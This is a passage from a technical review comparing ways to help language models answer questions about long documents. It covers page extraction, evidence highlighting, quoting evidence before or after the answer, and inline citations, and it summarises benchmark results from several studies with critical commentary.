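A program can prevent copying errors by fetching the passages itself. Agrawal, Gao and Gajek (2024) call this in-context retrieval in *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?*. They number a document's passages as pages. The first call returns the numbers of up to five relevant pages, and the second call contains only those pages and the question. They also repeat the instructions every 10,000 tokens within the document during the first call, which they call reprompting.

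The combination raised the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 by an average of 16 points on documents of 80,000 tokens. An answer counts as right if it contains every word of the reference answer, or if the reference answer contains every word of it. Agrawal and colleagues also tested each part by itself, so readers can separate the two effects.

| Model and dataset | Baseline | Instructions repeated | Pages extracted | Both |
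| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Natural Questions | 48.9 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SQuAD | 72.0 | 70.4 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, HotpotQA | 50.4 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, PubMed | 66.0 | 77.1 | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| Claude 2.1, Natural Questions | 44.4 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude 2.1, SQuAD | 60.4 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 84.4 |
| Claude 2.1, HotpotQA | 41.2 | 56.0 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
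| Claude 2.1, PubMed | 75.1 | 88.0 | 94.7 | 95.1 |

Averaged over the eight rows, extraction alone added about 12 points and repetition alone about 8. Using both added less than the sum of these gains, so the two methods probably fix some of the same mistakes. Much of the improvement was on pages that the model missed with the baseline prompt. When the answer was 10,000 tokens into an 80,000-token SQuAD document, GPT-4 Turbo found it 26% of the time with the baseline prompt and 78% of the time with both methods.

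Claude 2.1 did slightly worse on Natural Questions with extraction alone. On that dataset and on HotpotQA, repeating the instructions in a single call beat the two-call combination. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that five pages were too few, because these documents contain several somewhat relevant pages.

The baseline prompt already asks for the page that contains the answer. When Agrawal and colleagues removed that request but still gave GPT-4 Turbo the whole document, its score at 40,000 tokens fell from 70.0 to 53.6 on SQuAD and from 82.0 to 68.4 on PubMed. This is strong evidence that asking for the page helped this model, although the published prompts don't show whether the page number came before the answer.

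When asked only to name the page, the model was right 87.6% of the time on SQuAD and 94.8% on PubMed. Finding the passage was easier for it than answering, which is the assumption behind extract-then-answer.

Selecting pages from the whole document at once was still the weak step. When Agrawal and colleagues cut each document into pieces of 10,000 tokens and extracted up to five pages from every piece, GPT-4 Turbo's HotpotQA score with extraction alone rose from 56.4 to 78.0. The last call could contain up to 40 pages instead of five, so a complete selection seems to have mattered more than a short one for these multi-hop questions. However, this method needs nine calls per question instead of two, and the score on Natural Questions fell by 3 points.

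### Removing text that misleads

Discarding the original text makes more sense if some of it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested this on short prompts by adding a user's opinion to trivia questions. When asked which actor plays in the band Dogstar and told that the user thought it might be Johnny Depp, LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed. In their method, the model rewrites the prompt without the opinion in one call, then answers from the rewritten text in a second. With this method, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

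| Prompt for the answer (200 questions) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original, with the opinion | 62.8% |
| Original, plus an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| Original and rewritten text together | 74.5% |
| Rewritten text alone | 80.3% |
| Question without any opinion | 82.0% |

Accuracy was about 6 points higher when the model saw only the rewritten text than when it also saw the original. On math problems that included an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, the two-step method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

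But rewriting also removes helpful hints. When the user suggested the right answer, the model did better with the original prompt than with the plain question, and it lost that advantage with the rewritten text.

In the rowing club's notice, line 1 is like the misleading opinion because it puts the Heron in the wrong shed. Leaving it out would protect the second call from that mistake. But to know that line 1 is out of date, the model has to compare it with line 5, which is already half of the reasoning the question requires.

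### Training a model to extract

If poor extraction is the bottleneck, training might remove it. Li, Verga and colleagues (2024), in *ALR²*, compared several prompts on Command-R, a 35-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere, and then trained the model to retrieve and reason. They used RULER's versions of HotpotQA and SQuAD. The table shows exact-match scores averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens:

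| Method | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-only prompting | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Quotes first, in one reply | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Relevant sentences first, answer in a second turn | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| System 2 Attention | 39.2 | 43.3 |
| Trained to answer directly | 68.3 | 64.2 |
| ALR², trained to extract and then answer | 76.7 | 72.1 |

Only the System 2 Attention prompt explicitly discards the earlier conversation. The ALR² formula keeps the document in the answering step, so its scores are evidence for a separate extraction step, not for removing the document. System 2 Attention did worst, but discarding the earlier text may not be the reason. Its prompt asks for the part of the text free of the user's opinion, which makes little sense for encyclopedia passages.

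The quotes-first row reports a direct test of evidence-first prompting, using a prompt modelled on Anthropic's advice. The prompt made no difference on HotpotQA and lowered the score by 4 points on SQuAD. Command-R wrote an average of 2.2 quotes with this prompt and 7.5 sentences with the two-turn prompt. Li and colleagues think that the longer lists helped with multi-hop questions but added clutter on SQuAD, where each question needs only one sentence. The sample answer in the quotes-first prompt also ends with a reference number, which exact-match scoring would penalise unless the program strips it.

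With the two-turn prompt, 61.1% of the sentences that Command-R extracted for HotpotQA matched no sentence in the document. This measure is strict and may count reworded copies as inventions, but Command-R did invent some sentences. One question asked which device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was designed for. The document's answer is the keyboard's function keys. Command-R invented a sentence saying that the Siri Remote is also compatible with the program, then answered "Siri Remote".

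Li and colleagues trained ALR² on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 25,000 from SQuAD, with the supporting sentences labelled. The model learnt to write out those sentences and then the answer. The share of extracted sentences that matched nothing in the text fell to 0.3%, and the share of needed facts that the model extracted rose from 34% to 69%.

ALR² scored 30.8 points higher than answer-only prompting on HotpotQA. Training the model to answer directly accounts for 22.4 of those points, which leaves 8.4 for the extraction step. On SQuAD, ALR² beat the directly trained model by 7.9 points. Both figures may overstate the benefit of extraction, because ALR² was also trained on labels showing which sentences matter, and the directly trained model wasn't. On two datasets outside the training data, ALR² beat direct training by 11.8 points (StrategyQA) and 2.7 points (TriviaQA).

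At 128,000 tokens, ALR² led the directly trained model by about 18 points on both HotpotQA and SQuAD, but GPT-4o's gains from extraction had shrunk. Extraction quality could explain the difference. At that length, ALR² still found 67% of the needed facts, while Command-R with the two-turn prompt found 22%, down from 41% at 64,000 tokens.

### Rewarding evidence that makes the answer more likely

Labels for supporting sentences are expensive, and a model trained on them doesn't learn to revise its choice of passages. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its attempts succeed. The model keeps an editable list of evidence. It can add a passage, drop one, explain how two are connected, or answer, in any order. The document stays in view, so the model can go back for a passage it missed.

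The reward depends on how much the list helps a small separate model, which sees only the question and the list, to predict the right answer. Let ℓ(*E*) be the average negative log-probability that this model gives to the tokens of the right answer when it sees the evidence *E*. A lower number means a more likely answer. The value of the list is

V(*E*) = (ℓ(no evidence) − ℓ(*E*)) ÷ ℓ(no evidence)

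In the Heron example, with invented numbers, ℓ is 2.0 with no evidence, still 2.0 with line 3 or line 5 alone, and 0.5 with both. The pair has a value of (2.0 − 0.5) ÷ 2.0 = 0.75, and each line alone has a value of zero. If the model adds line 5 and then line 3, a reward for immediate progress alone would go entirely to line 3. Gao and Marttinen therefore add a hindsight term, the value that the final list would lose without the passage, which is 0.75 for either line. They weight progress at 0.6 and hindsight at 0.4, so (ignoring a cap on the progress term) the reward is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for line 5 and 0.75 for line 3. The model also receives a reward for dropping a misleading passage, such as line 1, if this raises the list's value.

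They compared this with simpler training on the same data. The scores are for LongBench v2, a benchmark of realistic tasks with long documents:

| Model | Before training | Reward for right answers | Reward for answers and labelled evidence | MAVEN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 48.8 |

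MAVEN beat the best alternative by 3 to 4 points for each model. Rewarding only right answers helped little, and rewarding overlap with labelled evidence added just over a point, so the gain probably came from the feedback on individual changes to the list. The method needs questions with known answers only during training.

### Highlighting instead of removing

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, keep the whole document and have a small model put tags around the important passages, up to 15% of the text in the question-answering tests. A larger model then answers from the tagged document. They train only the small model, using the quality of those answers rather than labels showing which passages are evidence.

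With Qwen3-14B as the larger model, highlighting raised the exact-match score on HotpotQA from 55.6% to 60.6%. The best of five methods for automatically improving the prompt reached 59.3%. On SQuAD 2.0, highlighting raised the score from 58.6% to 66.1%, while the best of those methods reached 64.4%.

This study also has the cleanest test of removing the document. Li, Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B only the passages that the small model had selected:

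| What the larger model sees | HotpotQA, exact match | Shopping, right product in top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole text, no highlights | 55.6% | 2.26% |
| Whole text, random highlights | 52.1% | 2.38% |
| Selected passages only | 52.5% | 2.74% |
| Whole text, selected passages highlighted | 60.6% | 2.88% |

With the same selector, keeping the rest of the text scored 8 points higher on HotpotQA than removing it. Removing it scored lower than the plain prompt, as the break-even condition predicts for an incomplete selection. The small model picked out only about 72% of the words in the human-labelled supporting facts. The comparison is a little unfair to removal, because the small model was trained to highlight and might have chosen longer passages if it had been trained to extract.

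In the shopping test, the model predicts a customer's next purchase from a long history of product reviews. Most of that history is noise, and removing it produced most of the gain that highlighting did. Li, Shi and colleagues also had models that weren't trained to highlight mark the important passages themselves and then answer, which is close to evidence-first prompting. This raised the top-ten score by a relative 3 to 8% across five models, compared with 9 to 19% for the trained highlighter.

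The benefit was smaller with longer texts and with a stronger model. When Li, Shi and colleagues lengthened the HotpotQA texts to 32,000 tokens, the gain for Qwen3-14B fell from 5 points to 2. On the original texts, highlighting raised GPT-5 mini's score from 64.6% to 65.7%.

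## Evidence before the answer compared with evidence after it

Researchers can isolate the effect of order by requesting evidence in both prompts and changing only whether it comes before or after the answer. Both prompts then have the same output fields, the same instruction to rely on the supplied text, and the same permission to decline to answer.

Quoting evidence before answering can lead the model to correct its answer, or to get it wrong if the quoted line is outdated. Evidence quoted after the answer can't change it, so either order could be more accurate.

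An instruction to cite may improve a model's answers even if the citations come last. Comparing citations before the answer with citations after it does not measure this effect, because both prompts include the instruction.

### Knowledge-graph questions in both orders

The most recent test is in Canedo (2026), *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*. Canedo took 125 questions from two existing benchmarks and wrote prompts that each contained a question and up to 50 triples, the form in which a knowledge graph stores facts (for example, "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea"). The prompts went to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The standard prompt asks for a line starting with "Answer:" and then a list of the triples used. The evidence-first version asks for the list before the answer.

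The accuracy measure is word-overlap F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measure, evidence faithfulness, is the share of cited triples that match a triple in the prompt.

Over 1,500 trials, putting the evidence first raised evidence faithfulness by 0.028 and lowered answer F1 by 0.021. The drop in F1 is equivalent to losing full credit on between two and three of the 125 questions. Canedo gives no interval, significance test or per-model results for either change. Two other comparisons in the study give an idea of the uncertainty:

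| Change to the prompt | Change in F1 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated triples in place of all those not needed for the answer | +0.003 | −0.019 to +0.031 |
| 200 triples instead of 50 | +0.007 | −0.006 to +0.018 |
| Evidence before the answer instead of after it | −0.021 | Not reported |

The missing interval would include zero if it were as wide as the one in the first row, but not if it were as narrow as the one in the second. So the published figures aren't enough to show that evidence-first prompting lowered accuracy, but they don't suggest that it helped. The gain in evidence faithfulness is more likely to be real, because a comparison of that measure on only 77 questions had an interval of about ±0.022.

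Canedo concludes that the models selected better evidence but didn't reason better. The measure doesn't quite support the claim about selection, because it counts any triple in the prompt as faithful, even one that has nothing to do with the question. The gain may only mean that the models invented or garbled fewer triples. Unlike citation faithfulness, evidence faithfulness also doesn't test whether a model used the triples to reach its answer.

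Better selection could have helped only a little on this task. On 77 questions, Canedo measured an F1 of 0.752 when the prompt contained only the triples needed to reach the answer, and 0.730 when it contained 50 triples, including distractors. That difference could easily be chance. If a model does about as well with the full list as with a perfect selection, writing out its own selection can't help much. It could help more with a document of 100,000 tokens, where finding the passage is much harder than finding a line in a list of 50.

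The triples also lacked at least one reference answer for 25 of the 117 questions that Canedo could check, so neither order could lead to a complete answer to those questions from the supplied facts alone.

Telling the models to think step by step didn't help either. It lowered F1 by 0.020 on questions that needed two facts, 0.043 on those that needed three and 0.031 on those that needed four. These figures also lack intervals.

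### Only the supplied facts, when there are none

The largest effect Canedo found comes from the grounding restriction, the standard prompt's instruction to answer using only the provided facts. F1 was 0.035 when Canedo replaced the facts with "No facts are available", and 0.299 when the prompt simply told the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. The simpler prompt also dropped the required format, but a reworded version of the restriction gave a similarly low score of 0.019.

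The models followed the prompt, but the scorer gave them no credit for doing so. The result doesn't measure how much the restriction lowers accuracy when the prompt contains the needed facts.

Canedo's results show how a mismatched baseline can reverse a finding. Canedo first compared models given facts and a grounding restriction with models given neither. On questions that needed four facts, F1 was 0.208 with the facts and 0.545 without them, so the facts seemed to hurt performance. When both prompts contained the restriction, F1 without the facts was only 0.061, and Canedo withdrew the original finding. The same mistake is possible in any comparison where only the evidence prompt, and not the answer-only prompt, contains a grounding restriction.

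Canedo also tried to measure how much the restriction lowered scores when the right facts were present, but the result depended on the scoring program. The program first looks for a line starting with "Answer:", which the strict prompt requires. If it finds none, a fallback tries to find the answer in ordinary prose. The permissive prompt, which lets models add their own knowledge, doesn't require the line. The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the fallback on (*p* = 0.005) and 0.039 higher with it off (*p* = 0.041). Both results come from the same replies, so more data wouldn't settle the question.

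This problem probably doesn't explain the 0.021 drop from putting evidence first, because the scorer never used the fallback for replies to the strict prompt. It matters more for studies that compare an evidence prompt with a free-form answer, since asking for evidence often changes the layout of the reply.

In another experiment, Canedo gave the models triples from a different question. F1 fell to 0.005 with the strict prompt and to 0.231 with the permissive one. Almost all of the 0.231 came from questions the models could already answer from memory. In the break-even formula, a grounding restriction can push *a*₀, the accuracy after a bad selection, close to zero, which matters most for extract-then-answer.

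### Quotes before or after a verdict

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, compared asking for evidence before the answer with asking for it after, on five tasks in which a model reads a text and picks a label. The texts are short passages with a proposed answer to a question (MultiRC), research abstracts with a scientific claim (SciFact), Wikipedia comments that may be personal attacks (WikiAttack), articles about clinical trials (Evidence Inference), and medical reviews with a health claim (HealthFC). They used 300 items from each dataset and put four or six worked examples in each prompt.

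The table shows the percentage of correct labels. "After" means the model gave the label and then quoted its evidence, and "before" means it quoted the evidence first.

| Dataset | GPT-4: no evidence | After | Before | Gemini 1.5 Pro: no evidence | After | Before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
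| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

GPT-4 did better with the label first on four of the five datasets, by 3.6 to 5.2 points. Elbakian and Carton call the differences on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC significant, and they found no significant differences for Gemini. They nevertheless say in their introduction that order doesn't matter. They don't name their significance test, but it must have matched the items in the two conditions, because if the two sets of answers were independent, each of GPT-4's three significant differences would be only about 1.3 to 1.5 standard errors.

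On Evidence Inference and HealthFC, GPT-4 scored 6 to 10 points higher than with answer-only prompting even when it gave its quotes after the answer. Those quotes can't have influenced the answer. The worked examples may have helped, because they also contained evidence and so showed the model which parts of a text matter. A gain over answer-only prompting therefore doesn't prove that the model benefited from writing its evidence first.

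Part of the gain could also come from dropping difficult items. The published counts imply that Elbakian and Carton excluded every item for which the model failed to produce a valid quote. For GPT-4 with evidence first, that was 40% of Evidence Inference, so the 88.8% was calculated from 179 of the 300 items. The prompt without evidence had no such exclusions. This weakens the only result in GPT-4's column that favours quoting first.

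Elbakian and Carton also gave the models the full text together with the evidence that human annotators had marked. GPT-4 then scored 94.7% on both SciFact and HealthFC, far higher than with evidence it had selected itself. The main limit on accuracy for these datasets was therefore how well GPT-4 selected evidence. On HealthFC, GPT-4 made 55 errors when it selected evidence before answering. In 40 of them, it had missed most of the marked evidence, and it answered correctly when given that evidence.

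In 30 of the 50 errors on SciFact, by contrast, GPT-4 had quoted too much. It had found the marked evidence, or there was none to find, and it answered correctly when given the text with only the annotators' selection. SciFact includes claims that the abstract doesn't address, and WikiAttack includes comments that aren't attacks. Asking for evidence before the verdict may lead a model to quote something anyway and then choose a label to match. The low precision of the quotes in GPT-4's wrong answers, 0.12 on SciFact and 0.18 on WikiAttack, fits this explanation.

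A model can also make mistakes when it answers first. One SciFact claim was that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells. According to the abstract's first sentence, such cells can look and behave very differently. GPT-4 labelled the claim "no information" and then gave an empty list of evidence. Given only that first sentence, it correctly chose "contradict".

Researchers were comparing these two orders before long documents became common inputs. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) calls them "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain". *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) reports that when a model judged whether a text was positive or negative, its accuracy was 85% with the explanation first, 88% with the explanation last and 92% with no explanation. The explanations were importance scores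 for individual words, which are much less natural to reason from than quotes.

### Training one model in each order

A model might do badly with evidence first only because it was trained little on that format. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* by training the same 7-billion-parameter model once for each order. Both versions write out their reasoning first, then one gives its answer followed by the citations, while the other reverses that order. The training rewarded correct citations and similarity to a reference answer.

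GPT-4o judged how much of the reference answer each reply covered and whether it avoided contradicting that answer. These two columns concern accuracy, while the last concerns citation quality:

| Test set and order | Coverage | No contradiction | Citation F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial law, answer first | 72.1 | 85.5 | 70.2 |
| Commercial law, citations first | 70.7 | 85.3 | 65.5 |
| Tax law, answer first | 25.0 | 60.0 | 24.8 |
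| Tax law, citations first | 27.7 | 53.3 | 21.7 |

On commercial law, the order barely affected the answers but made the citations clearly worse. The tax results are noisier, and one accuracy measure rose while the other fell. The averages cover three rounds of answers from each trained model, but each order had only one training run, so part of the difference could be due to chance variation in training.

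Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that writing the answer helps the model settle which laws to cite, which is the opposite of the usual argument for evidence-first prompting. However, the model reasons before it writes either the answer or the citations, and it can discuss the relevant laws in that reasoning. The experiment therefore tests where to put the final list of citations more than whether to look for evidence before answering.

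### Notes before an answer that has citations anyway

In *CoTAR*, Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) required citations in every answer and varied what the model wrote before it. Without guidance, the model answered immediately. With span guidance, it first copied the relevant words from each passage. With sentence guidance, it first wrote sentences explaining how each passage answered the question, and with passage guidance, it first listed only the numbers of the relevant passages. The comparison tests the effect of adding evidence before an answer that already has citations, so the amount of text changes along with the order.

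The study measures answer quality and citation quality, but not the share of answers that are correct. Its answer-quality score averages similarity of meaning, overlap of wording, and a classifier's estimate of whether the reply is factually consistent with a human-written answer. The classifier's estimate comes closest to measuring accuracy.

For GPT-4 on QuoteSum, a dataset of questions with passages and human-written answers, the average score rose with all three kinds of guidance. The parts of the score moved differently, though. This table shows the change in points, averaged over three styles of citation:

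| What GPT-4 wrote first | Overlap of wording | Factual consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied words | +2.3 | −0.2 |
| Explanatory sentences | +3.5 | +0.9 |
| Passage numbers | +1.7 | −0.9 |

Most of the improvement was in wording, as we'd expect if the notes made the answers follow the passages more closely, because the human writers had copied from the same passages. Factual consistency rose only when the notes were explanatory sentences, which already contain part of the reasoning. These results show no gain in accuracy from quotes or passage numbers, which are closer to evidence-first prompting.

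Berchansky and colleagues also trained two smaller models to use the guidance. On QuoteSum, Mistral 7B's average answer score rose in all nine combinations of guidance and citation style. Flan-T5 XXL gained up to 4.4 points with explanatory sentences, but copying words first lowered its score by 2.0 points when it cited after each sentence and by 3.4 when it cited passages at the end.

Copying first can help, as in one example where the trained Mistral model was asked what GPI stands for. Without guidance, it gave three expansions, including the Georgia Budget and Policy Institute. With span guidance, it copied only "general paralysis of the insane" and gave that answer, which matched the reference.

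### A draft answer and evidence together

A system doesn't have to choose between the two orders. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, use both in a procedure with three stages:

1. The model drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages.
2. The model looks at each passage separately, decides whether it is useful, and writes down what it says about the question.
3. The model merges the statements from both stages into a final answer.

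After each of the first two stages, a classifier removes statements that the cited passages don't support. The passages stay in the model's context during the last stage.

Qian and colleagues measured both accuracy and citation quality, and they removed one part at a time to see how much it contributed. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Citation F1 |
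| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer with citations | 38.4 | 69.5 |
| All three stages | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Without the draft answer | 39.2 | 73.6 |
| Without the evidence from single passages | 38.6 | 75.4 |
| Without the classifier | 41.6 | 68.9 |

The evidence-only version was just 0.7 points more accurate than the draft-only version. Using both added 2 to 3 points. The two stages seem to find different correct answers, so merging them catches more. The accuracy measure favours merging because it counts the acceptable answers in a reply and doesn't penalise additional wrong ones. Removing the classifier lowered citation F1 by almost 9 points but hardly changed accuracy. This is another case where checking the citations made answers easier to verify without making them more accurate.

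The gain on ASQA didn't carry over to every kind of question. Llama 3's accuracy on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, fell from 12.2% to 8.4% with the full procedure. A model that reads one passage at a time can't connect facts from two of them. Qwen2.5 7B still gained 2.2 points on the same questions. Averaged over four datasets, the five models' accuracy changed by −0.6 to +0.7 points, while their citation F1 rose by 6 to 12 points.

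### A search program before or after the model

In the remaining comparisons, a search program often selects the evidence instead of the model. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, built a benchmark called LAB from six datasets of long documents, including research papers, contracts and government reports. The documents average about 1,300 to 8,500 words, depending on the dataset. They compared three procedures:

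- With one-step citation, the model reads the whole document and puts passage numbers after each statement.
- With post-hoc evidence, the model answers from the whole document and a search program then looks for passages that support the answer.
- With retrieval first, a search program picks two to five passages and the model answers from those alone.

LAB measures both accuracy, which it calls response quality, and citation quality. The table shows the averages over the six datasets, with response quality before the slash and evidence quality after it:

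| Model | One-step citation | Post-hoc evidence | Retrieval first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 55.0 / 60.3 | 54.8 / 47.2 | 49.0 / 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 / 52.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 47.2 / 45.0 |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on the tasks | 62.5 / 68.3 | 61.7 / 57.2 | 54.2 / 54.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.8 / 26.3 | 39.2 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 44.5 |
| Longchat 7B | 31.5 / 10.5 | 32.5 / 40.5 | 29.7 / 36.3 |

Citing while answering barely changed response quality but strongly affected evidence quality. GPT-4 cited better evidence than the search program did, and the two small models without task training cited much worse evidence.

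Retrieval first, which supplies the evidence before the answer, had the lowest response quality for every model. It scored 5.8 points lower than post-hoc evidence for GPT-4 and 7.5 points lower for Flan-T5. The gap was smaller for the weaker models, whose post-hoc scores were already lower. This doesn't show that evidence-first prompting is harmful, because the procedure also removes the rest of the document and leaves the selection to a search program. On Evidence Inference, the search program rarely found the right passages, with an evidence F1 of only 31%, and GPT-4's response quality fell from 87 to 74. On Natural Questions, where one passage is enough, GPT-4's response quality rose from 52 to 58.

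These models are now far behind the best ones. GPT-4 also answered at most 100 questions per dataset, and every result comes from a single run, so its 0.2-point advantage for one-step citation over post-hoc evidence is too small to show which method is better.

More recent work has focused on which procedure gives better citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that write citations along with the answer and methods that add them to a draft, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. On questions from ALCE, the more elaborate post-hoc method included 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its counterpart that cites while answering. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, citing while answering scored higher on a combination of precision and recall (94% against 77%), but included only 27% of the reference citations, against 74% for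 the post-hoc method.

Human raters gave the post-hoc methods 78% for "answer correctness" and the others 69%. Despite its name, this score measures whether the cited evidence supports every claim in the reply, so a false answer with a supporting source would count as correct. The study therefore measures only citation quality.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) likewise reports citation quality, not accuracy, for its post-hoc method, which matches each generated citation to the closest passage. The method identified the right evidence more often than the baseline, but the passages it chose fitted their claims less well.

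### Using late evidence to filter answers

Evidence given after an answer can still help a system decide whether to show it. Buchmann and colleagues tested this by having a classifier score how well the evidence supported each answer. They sorted the answers by score and calculated the average response quality of the top answer, the top two, and so on until all were included.

For GPT-3.5 with post-hoc evidence, sorting by support beat a random order by 17 points on Natural Questions and by 19 on ContractNLI, where the model judges whether a contract implies a statement. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the advantage was only 3 points. Buchmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of facts in an answer. A single fact usually has one supporting passage, but QASPER answers often combine several facts, and models don't cite a source for every one.

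GPT-3.5 wrote its own citations for its QASPER answers. In a manual check of the 50 answers with the weakest support, the evidence was insufficient in 46 cases, but the answers still had an average F1 of 66%. A filter that removed them would have discarded many correct answers because their citations were incomplete.

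## Citations written into the answer

An inline citation usually follows the statement it supports, so it comes too late to change that statement. It can still affect the rest of the answer. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the first two statements of an answer, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ their citations. The probability of the reply is then

P(*s*₁ | *d*, *q*) × P(*c*₁ | *d*, *q*, *s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *d*, *q*, *s*₁, *c*₁) × P(*c*₂ | *d*, *q*, *s*₁, *c*₁, *s*₂)

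When each citation follows the statement it supports, the model writes the first statement before it has cited anything. In the reply "The Heron is now in the south shed (line 5). Members can book boats there only on the day itself (line 3)," the reference to line 5 can influence the second sentence but not the first. Studies of inline citation therefore provide little evidence about the effect of finding evidence first, but they do show what happens to accuracy when a model has to cite as it writes.

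### LongCite's correctness ratio

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared cited and uncited answers to 1,000 questions and requests about long documents in English and Chinese. For the uncited answers, the model received only the document and the question. For the cited answers, the prompt numbered every sentence of the document and included one worked example. The model had to divide its answer into statements and put the numbers of the supporting sentences after each statement.

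A program then removed the citations, and GPT-4o rated each answer for accuracy and completeness against a reference answer. The correctness ratio compares the two sets of ratings:

correctness ratio = (correctness with citations ÷ correctness without citations) × 100%

For example, GPT-4o's summaries of government reports scored 46.0 with citations and 61.3 without, which gives a ratio of 75%. Below 100%, the cited answers were worse. These are the ratios for seven models from 2024, all now outdated:

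| Model | Average | Mixed requests | Questions on one document | HotpotQA | Chinese web search | Report summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99% | 95% | 101% | 108% | 94% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 96% | 94% | 103% | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| GLM-4 | 95% | 87% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 94% | 100% | 95% | 102% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80% | 95% | 92% | 97% | 75% |
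| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 89% | 87% | 96% | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 86% | 87% | 99% | 76% | 80% |

Before rounding, the cited answers scored lower in 29 of the 35 combinations of model and task. The result for any single combination is less reliable. Claude 3 Sonnet's 108% on HotpotQA comes from a rise of 6 points on 200 questions, equivalent to twelve more fully correct answers, and there are only 50 mixed requests.

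The ratio averaged 99% on HotpotQA and 87% on report summaries across the seven models. HotpotQA answers are often a name or a date, which needs one or two citations. A summary has many statements and needs a citation for nearly all of them.

The prompt for cited answers also added the sentence numbers, the worked example and the division into statements, so the cause could be any of these or the citing itself. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a narrower comparison, which ALCE did not include. It starts from the prompt that Gao and colleagues wrote for ALCE, which tells the model to use only the search results and to cite them, and deletes the instructions about citing. The restriction to the search results and the requested tone stay the same. Answers were more accurate and more fluent without the citation instructions.

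Adding citations to a finished answer avoids the loss. When GLM-4 answered first and inserted the citations in a second step, it left the wording of its answers unchanged, so the ratio was 100% on every task.

### Training on answers with citations

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models did worse because answers with citations differ from the answers in their training data. To test whether training could fix this, they created 44,600 examples by having GLM-4 write questions and answers about long documents and then add citations to the answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B on these examples and general instruction data to produce LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B.

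The trained models have correctness ratios of 107% and 109%, which seems to show that citing made them more accurate. But the uncited scores in these ratios come from two other models, LongSFT-8B and LongSFT-9B. Zhang and colleagues trained those on the same questions and answers with the citations left out. Each ratio therefore compares two different models, whereas the ratios in the table above compare one model under two prompts. The official chat versions provide another baseline:

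| Base model | LongCite, with citations | LongSFT, without citations | Ratio | Official chat version, without citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7 | 67.6 | 107% | 60.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.4 | 65.6 | 109% | 70.8 |

LongCite-9B was no more accurate than the ordinary chat version of GLM-4-9B. Its ratio is high partly because LongSFT-9B scored poorly, especially on report summaries, where it scored 46.4 and the chat version scored 61.6. LongCite-9B scored 59.6 on those summaries, which is 128% of LongSFT-9B's score. Without the summaries, the average ratio is about 104% for both model sizes.

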